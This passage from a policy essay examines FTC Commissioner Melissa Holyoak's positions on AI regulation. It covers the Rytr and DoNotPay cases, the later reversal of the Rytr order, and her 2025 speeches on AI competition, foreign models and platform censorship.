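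A general-purpose chatbot can do what Rytr's tool did. Consumer Reports asked ChatGPT for ten fake five-star reviews of a restaurant in Washington, and it supplied them. The group still thought the unfairness test might give a different result for ChatGPT, since anticipating every misuse of a general system takes more work and restrictions could block good uses. The FTC could therefore have condemned Rytr's tool without condemning every chatbot, but Holyoak worried that developers could not rely on the agency to make that distinction.

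### The ban and the message it sent

Holyoak also argued, correctly, that the order went too far even if Rytr had broken the law, because it banned every review service and not just the features that invited abuse. It would have prohibited a new Rytr tool that asked buyers for a receipt, put ten questions to them about the product and turned their answers into a single review. Yet it did not clearly stop subscribers from generating fake reviews with Rytr's general writing tools, as long as the company did not advertise the tools for that purpose.

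Three consumer groups had asked the FTC to also require Rytr to block prompts clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk. The FTC declined because it thought the ban was broad enough. Adopting the proposal instead of the ban would have dealt with the worst conduct and let honest users keep their drafting tool.

Holyoak's last objection, as in the Coulter case, was that the FTC was using a settlement to advance an untested legal theory. She added that other companies may change their behavior after such a settlement for fear of the same treatment. There is some evidence that companies paid attention. Kelley Drye advised any company that serves third parties to study the case, whether or not it uses AI. The Software & Information Industry Association's *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) asked the Commission to withdraw the order because it would extend liability to tools with many uses.

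In letters replying to the association and other critics, the FTC (2024) wrote that the case was "narrowly focused" on its facts and that merely offering a review generator was not illegal. This should have reassured some developers, but the FTC sent the letters almost three months after announcing the case and did not put the limit into the complaint or the order. Holyoak never named a product that a company had abandoned because of the case. In her January 2025 speech, she said the message to entrepreneurs was "do not invest in innovation", a large claim about an order against one feature that its maker had already dropped.

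### The DoNotPay case

On the same day as the Rytr vote, Holyoak voted to charge DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". It said its service could produce valid legal documents and would replace a $200 billion legal industry. According to the FTC (2024), DoNotPay had not tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and it employed no attorneys. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) noted that a glowing quotation DoNotPay attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* came from a high school student's opinion piece on a blog the newspaper hosted.

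In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) repeated her point that such cases help honest AI companies. She hoped AI would make many services cheaper, and she did not want the case to discourage alternatives to expensive lawyers. Khan joined her statement. The Commission was unanimous in all Operation AI Comply cases except Rytr.

DoNotPay was an easier case because the company had made the claims itself, to its paying customers. The FTC did not have to guess what customers would do with the product or weigh its benefits. Holyoak's two votes were consistent because she would punish a company for deceiving people about its AI but not for deception its customers might commit.

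### The Commission reverses itself

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to reexamine its existing orders and settlements and, where it saw good reason, to try to change or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025, five weeks after Holyoak left, Ferguson and Meador voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order. *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, described this as the first FTC action to carry out the plan.

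The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. The Commission said a supplier can be liable for providing the means and instrumentalities of deception when it provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product unlawfully. It found that none of these three situations applied to Rytr. It also found, as Holyoak had argued, that the complaint lacked an adequate allegation of likely injury and a proper weighing of benefits. The Commission reasoned that because the order against Rytr corrected no violation, it had no value to consumers and therefore unduly burdened innovation.

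The order's most prominent quotations, including the list of pencils and printers, came from Ferguson's dissent. The Commission relied on Holyoak's dissent for one point, that the FTC had never alleged that anyone published the reviews. In the footnote it cited, Holyoak also conceded that some of the drafts would probably be fake reviews if used, but the Commission left that out.

The Commission's reasoning has other weaknesses. It said the original complaint acknowledged legitimate uses of the tool, but the paragraph it cited says only that Rytr produced "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort", which the previous majority had considered a danger. The Commission also did not identify any product that the order had delayed or prevented.

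Holyoak's complaint about settlements applies to this decision too. Rytr agreed to the reversal, so nobody defended the original theory and no court ruled on it. The Commission reversed itself on the same facts after its membership changed. A future majority could bring a similar case against another company, and would do better to start with evidence of posted reviews.

The FTC has continued to act against fake reviews themselves. On the day it released Rytr, it warned ten companies about possible violations of its Consumer Review Rule, which prohibits practices such as writing fake reviews, paying for positive ones and suppressing negative ones. The Commission adopted the rule unanimously in August 2024, when Holyoak was a member, according to Gennaro's *FTC Warns 10 Companies About Their Consumer Reviews* (2025). Each violation can cost up to $53,088, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC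 Issues Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026).

This approach fits Holyoak's view that the law should punish the person who deceives consumers, not the toolmaker. It also requires the FTC to find those people one business at a time, while AI lets each of them produce thousands of reviews. In May 2026 the Justice Department, acting on a notification from the FTC, joined Illinois in suing Premium Home Service and its owner for civil penalties, partly over alleged violations of the rule, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026).

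## The 2025 speeches: new entrants, dominant firms and foreign rivals

Holyoak's dissent in the Rytr case concerned one small company. In three speeches in 2025, after Republicans had taken control of the FTC, she discussed who would be able to compete in the AI market as a whole. She feared that regulation would keep new firms out and help foreign rivals, which is a reason for the government to do less. But she also feared that a few large companies would end up controlling the most capable AI models, which is a reason for it to watch large companies closely and perhaps intervene.

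### Miami: DeepSeek and the incentive to innovate

Holyoak spoke to competition lawyers in Miami on 30 January 2025, ten days after the change of administration. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that appeared about as good as ChatGPT but much cheaper. Investors sold technology shares, cutting the value of the biggest companies by almost $1 trillion. The chipmaker Nvidia alone lost more than $593 billion, a record for a single day. Holyoak said the launch had upset expectations about which firms were leading. She wanted the FTC to help keep America first in AI by promoting competition, and to avoid holding the industry back with unclear rules or misguided cases.

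DeepSeek is awkward evidence for lighter regulation because it came from China, which has had its own rules for generative AI services since August 2023. Its success suggested that a newcomer could catch up with the leaders more cheaply than investors had believed. It also showed that American companies faced serious foreign competition, but not that American regulation had slowed them down.

Holyoak accused the Khan-era FTC of dampening firms' incentives to innovate, and Rytr was her only example of an AI case that had done so. In a footnote to her June speech, she cited a TechCrunch report that AI investment had risen 62 percent in 2024, to $110 billion, while startup funding overall fell 12 percent. These figures show no sign of a general slowdown in AI investment, although it might have grown even faster under a different FTC, and money for the largest AI companies doesn't necessarily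 help a firm of Rytr's size.

She also blamed the agency's slow merger reviews. Some founders start companies hoping to sell them to larger ones, so obstacles to mergers can discourage new firms. The government used to let many harmless mergers close before the statutory waiting period ended, and it granted 1,102 requests to close early in the last year of the Obama administration. The Biden administration suspended the practice. Holyoak estimated that the suspension delayed about 4,000 transactions over four years. But the usual waiting period is only 30 days, and she did not say how many of the deals involved AI. Easier mergers may also leave fewer independent competitors if promising AI startups sell themselves to Google or Microsoft.

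To help new entrants, Holyoak asked the FTC to study regulatory barriers to entry, including privacy laws that restrict the data available for training foundation models. She also suggested looking at data portability and interoperability, which let customers move their data between services or use competing services together.

### How regulation can protect large firms

Suppose a law requires every company that sells AI hiring software to pay for an annual audit costing $500,000. For a company with $5 billion in sales, the audit costs 0.01 percent of revenue. For a startup with $2 million in sales, it costs 25 percent. The startup may have to raise its prices or close, which would leave the large company with less competition. The audits may still be worthwhile if they prevent enough harm, but legislators should take the lost competition into account.

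Legislators often exempt small firms for this reason. In her 2024 speech, Holyoak had pointed out that firms may stay small to avoid crossing the threshold. If the audit requirement starts at 50 employees, hiring the fiftieth costs $500,000 on top of the salary. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found this behavior in France, where many labor regulations start at 50 employees and an unusual number of firms stay just below that size. A law can reduce the problem by phasing in its requirements or by basing them on how dangerous a product is.

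In April 2025 Holyoak applied the argument to privacy law in a speech to the International Association of Privacy Professionals, *Privacy Enforcement Priorities for the Digital Economy* (Holyoak, 2025). She noted that AI developers get training data by scraping the web, buying it, paying people to create it, or collecting it from users of their other products. If a law requires consent, people may give it to a company they already know and refuse a newcomer. A company with a popular email service can ask hundreds of millions of users, while a startup may have hardly anyone to ask. But she also saw that consent rules might make competition fairer by holding every firm to the same standard. She left the question open, cited no study that answered it, and called for "robust empirical analysis".

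The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, provides some evidence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside vendors that supplied them with services such as advertising. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for EU users. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent. That supports Holyoak's concern, but by the end of 2018 the effect had disappeared overall and remained only among advertising vendors.

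The evidence on new products is more favorable to her. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps may have depended on data practices that the law was meant to stop, so every exit may not have been a loss to consumers.

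Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, found a smaller loss for companies that use data. After the GDPR took effect, an intermediary serving online travel companies could observe about 12.5 percent fewer consumers. The remaining consumers were easier to track over time and more valuable to advertisers, which partly offset the loss.

All three GDPR studies concern websites and apps from before the generative AI boom. They make Holyoak's concern plausible for small companies that build products on other firms' models. The concern is less convincing for developers of foundation models, which spend far more on chips, energy and staff than they would be likely to spend on audits. In June, Holyoak described all three inputs as scarce and expensive.

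In January 2025 Holyoak voted for amendments to the children's privacy rule that require separate parental consent before a service shares a child's data with most third parties. Congress had authorized the FTC to write that rule, so her vote was consistent with her 2024 speech.

Holyoak also promised AI companies a "predictable" environment, which is harder to reconcile with her preference for individual cases over rules. A company can read a rule before it designs a product. Without one, it may have to guess how the commissioners will apply a word like "unfair" in Section 5, and the Rytr case showed that their reading can change when the Commission's membership does. A bad rule can still be predictable, so Holyoak could reasonably accept some uncertainty to avoid one, but she did not acknowledge the trade-off.

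### Open early, closed late

In *Antitrust and AI*, a speech at the US AI Summit in Washington on 3 June 2025, Holyoak (2025) described the market for foundation models as "a competition enthusiast's paradise", with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and others competing. But she expected it to consolidate. Companies spend a great deal to train a model before it has any customers, and a company with more customers can spread that cost more widely. A popular model also attracts developers, whose products attract more users, which makes the model more attractive to other developers.

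She warned about a strategy that economists call "open early, closed late", citing the economist Carl Shapiro's 2005 testimony to a federal antitrust commission. A company first offers outside developers generous access to its model. Developers build products on it, and their customers help make the model dominant. Once developers have few alternatives, the company raises its fees or restricts access.

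Suppose a startup sells AI tutoring at $1 a lesson and pays the model's owner 10 cents of that. It builds its software around the model and spends two years testing the lessons. If the owner then raises its fee to 70 cents, the startup can pay it or spend months rebuilding its product on another model. If an equally good model is available and easy to adopt, the startup will leave and the owner's strategy will fail. So the danger depends on how hard it is for developers to switch and whether good rivals remain.

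As evidence that AI was in the "open" phase, Holyoak pointed to cheap access, free software kits, tutorials and platforms where developers could share their work. A company that faced strong competition and had no plan to restrict access later would offer the same things. She gave no example of an AI company that had completed the second step by restricting access. Her warning was a reasonable prediction from economic theory, but it had less empirical support than the claim about compliance costs, for which the GDPR studies provide at least some evidence.

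### Why she still opposed rules in advance

Holyoak rejected the kind of rule that would require dominant AI companies to keep their models open on fair terms, because the FTC and the Justice Department are "antitrust enforcers, not regulators". She thought officials would probably reduce innovation and let a foreign company win if they decided how many competitors the market should have, what those companies should charge or which features they should offer. In her view, a company that becomes dominant by making the best product has done nothing wrong, and the government should act when a company excludes its rivals.

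She also doubted that anyone could yet define the AI market. A foundation model might compete with search engines, Photoshop, data analysis software, doctors, teachers and lawyers. That uncertainty is a good reason not to write detailed rules for the market, but it also makes her alternative harder, because the FTC usually has to define a market to prove that a company has monopolized it.

Timing is another problem. Under "open early, closed late", the harmful step comes after developers have become dependent, and a lawsuit can take years. The FTC made a similar claim in its 2020 lawsuit against Facebook, alleging that the company had opened its platform to app developers and then cut off some that might compete with it. Judge James Boasberg rejected that claim in 2021. He held that a company generally has no duty to deal with its competitors, and that any unlawful cutoffs had happened in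 2013, too long before the lawsuit for the FTC to obtain an injunction. Holyoak said the FTC was "vigilant and up to that task", but vigilance would not have changed the ruling that companies generally have no duty to deal with competitors.

Her vote on the FTC's study of AI partnerships shows that she wanted the agency to make few predictions. The study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, issued on 17 January 2025, Holyoak (2025) supported publishing the staff's report because it gave the public more detail about these deals than it had before. She dissented from the part on "areas to watch", where the staff discussed how the partnerships might affect competition, for instance by making it costly for an AI developer to change cloud providers.

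Holyoak joined the reasoning in Ferguson's (2025) *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. The study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships, and the staff admitted that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond its scope. Ferguson told readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He still took the underlying risk seriously. He thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the large technology companies, and wanted the FTC to make sure those companies did not blunt it by controlling AI developers.

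Less than five months later, Holyoak made broader predictions about the same industry with less evidence. She could answer that a commissioner's speech carries less authority than an official report, but the staff had also hedged their predictions. A warning about possible risks is useful in this market because developers may be unable to leave by the time there is proof.

### Her forecasts in late 2026

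Holyoak said in June 2025 that, to her knowledge, no firm was making a profit from foundation models alone. She predicted that investors would eventually tire of spending tens of billions of dollars a year on them, which would put more pressure on the market to consolidate. So far, investment has continued. The Next Web (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, reported Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which includes some items unrelated to AI. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July.

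Revenue on that scale weakens her account of products that investors must fund indefinitely, though it does not show that the companies make a profit. The spending also does not remove her worry about concentration, because so much of it comes from companies that already dominated other markets.

Holyoak warned that a company subsidized by a foreign adversary might sell AI far below cost, attract American customers and collect their personal data. Swift (2025) noted in *US enforcers 'vigilant' for anticompetitive 'clouds' in AI future, FTC's Holyoak says* that she did not name China or DeepSeek in that passage. She was right that cheap foreign AI would find American customers. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize,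 according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

But companies can download these open-weight models and run them on their own computers, so they don't have to send their customers' data to China. The House chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

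Cheap open-weight models also help with two of Holyoak's other concerns. A startup can enter the market without paying an American developer for access, and nobody can take back a model it has already downloaded, although the developer can stop releasing new versions. A broad ban on Chinese models would therefore raise costs for some of the new entrants she wanted to help. Holyoak recognized part of this conflict when she said low prices would benefit consumers but might justify "careful scrutiny" on security grounds. In the same speech, she said the government could not shield American firms from international competition. The chairs' proposal is closer to her position than a general ban because it covers only the uses where the security risk is greatest.

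In April, Holyoak had proposed a more direct remedy for data that does reach foreign governments. Foreign adversaries can buy Americans' location records and other sensitive data in bulk from data brokers. Congress had prohibited such sales in 2024, and she wanted the FTC to enforce the law.

### Censorship and the limits of restraint

In her Miami speech, Holyoak asked the FTC for restraint on AI and then urged it to act against "Big Tech censorship". She said that social media companies had suppressed certain views, typically those that offended progressives. She wanted the agency to study whether the companies applied their terms of service in ways users would not reasonably expect, and said that enforcement might follow. She also suggested investigating whether trust and safety professionals, who set and apply rules on harmful content, were working together to influence how AI moderates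 speech. In her statement on the partnerships report, she had said that contracts between cloud providers and AI developers might contain terms that restrict speech, but she identified no such contract.

Holyoak's remarks on censorship in Miami are the clearest case for calling her inconsistent. In 2024 she had warned against drawing conclusions from a few highly visible examples. In Miami she called lopsided censorship "common knowledge", relying on congressional reports, news coverage and Justice Alito's dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*. The Supreme Court had ruled that the plaintiffs in that case, which concerned government pressure on social media companies, lacked standing. Her sources contain real examples, but they cannot show how often platforms treated conservative users worse than others who broke the same rules.

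She replied that Congress had "already equipped" the FTC with the tools it needed in consumer protection and antitrust law. That is a fair answer for some of her proposals. If competing platforms secretly agreed on which views to suppress, the FTC could investigate the agreement under ordinary antitrust law. Holyoak cited a legal treatise's example of macaroni makers who agree to use cheaper wheat. Their agreement to make a worse product harms competition even if they sell as many pounds as before. Content moderation is harder to judge because many users prefer a platform that removes more posts. The FTC would have to prove both the agreement and the harm.

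Her consumer protection argument is weaker. She cited the FTC's 2024 settlement with GOAT, an online sneaker marketplace, as proof that the agency could police how platforms enforce their terms. That case concerned broken promises about shipping and refunds, which the FTC could check against the company's records. But officials would have to judge the content of posts to decide whether a platform had applied a rule on "hateful content" fairly.

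Earlier Republican chairs avoided such judgments. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, recall in *Comments of TechFreedom* that Timothy Muris refused in 2004 to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he could not evaluate the complaint without evaluating the news. In 2020 Joe Simons said the agency's authority covered commercial speech but not "political content curation". Holyoak did ask for a study before any enforcement, as she had for AI. But when an agency's members have already declared the censorship common knowledge, its investigation can pressure companies before anyone proves a violation. Holyoak had made the same complaint about the Rytr settlement.

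In July 2026, after Holyoak had left, the FTC applied a similar idea to AI systems themselves in a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. The Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on it. Under the draft, a company that steers its system's answers toward an ideological aim could avoid a charge of deception by clearly disclosing the aim, and Section 5 would override state laws that require such steering. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the First Amendment bars the government from deciding which answers are accurate enough. They also noted that the FTC had cited no survey, study or complaint data on what consumers expect. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) shares the FTC's concern about excessive state regulation, but it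 found the proposal vague and its claim to override state law doubtful, and pointed out that major AI companies already warn users that answers may be wrong. The comment period closed on 31 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.
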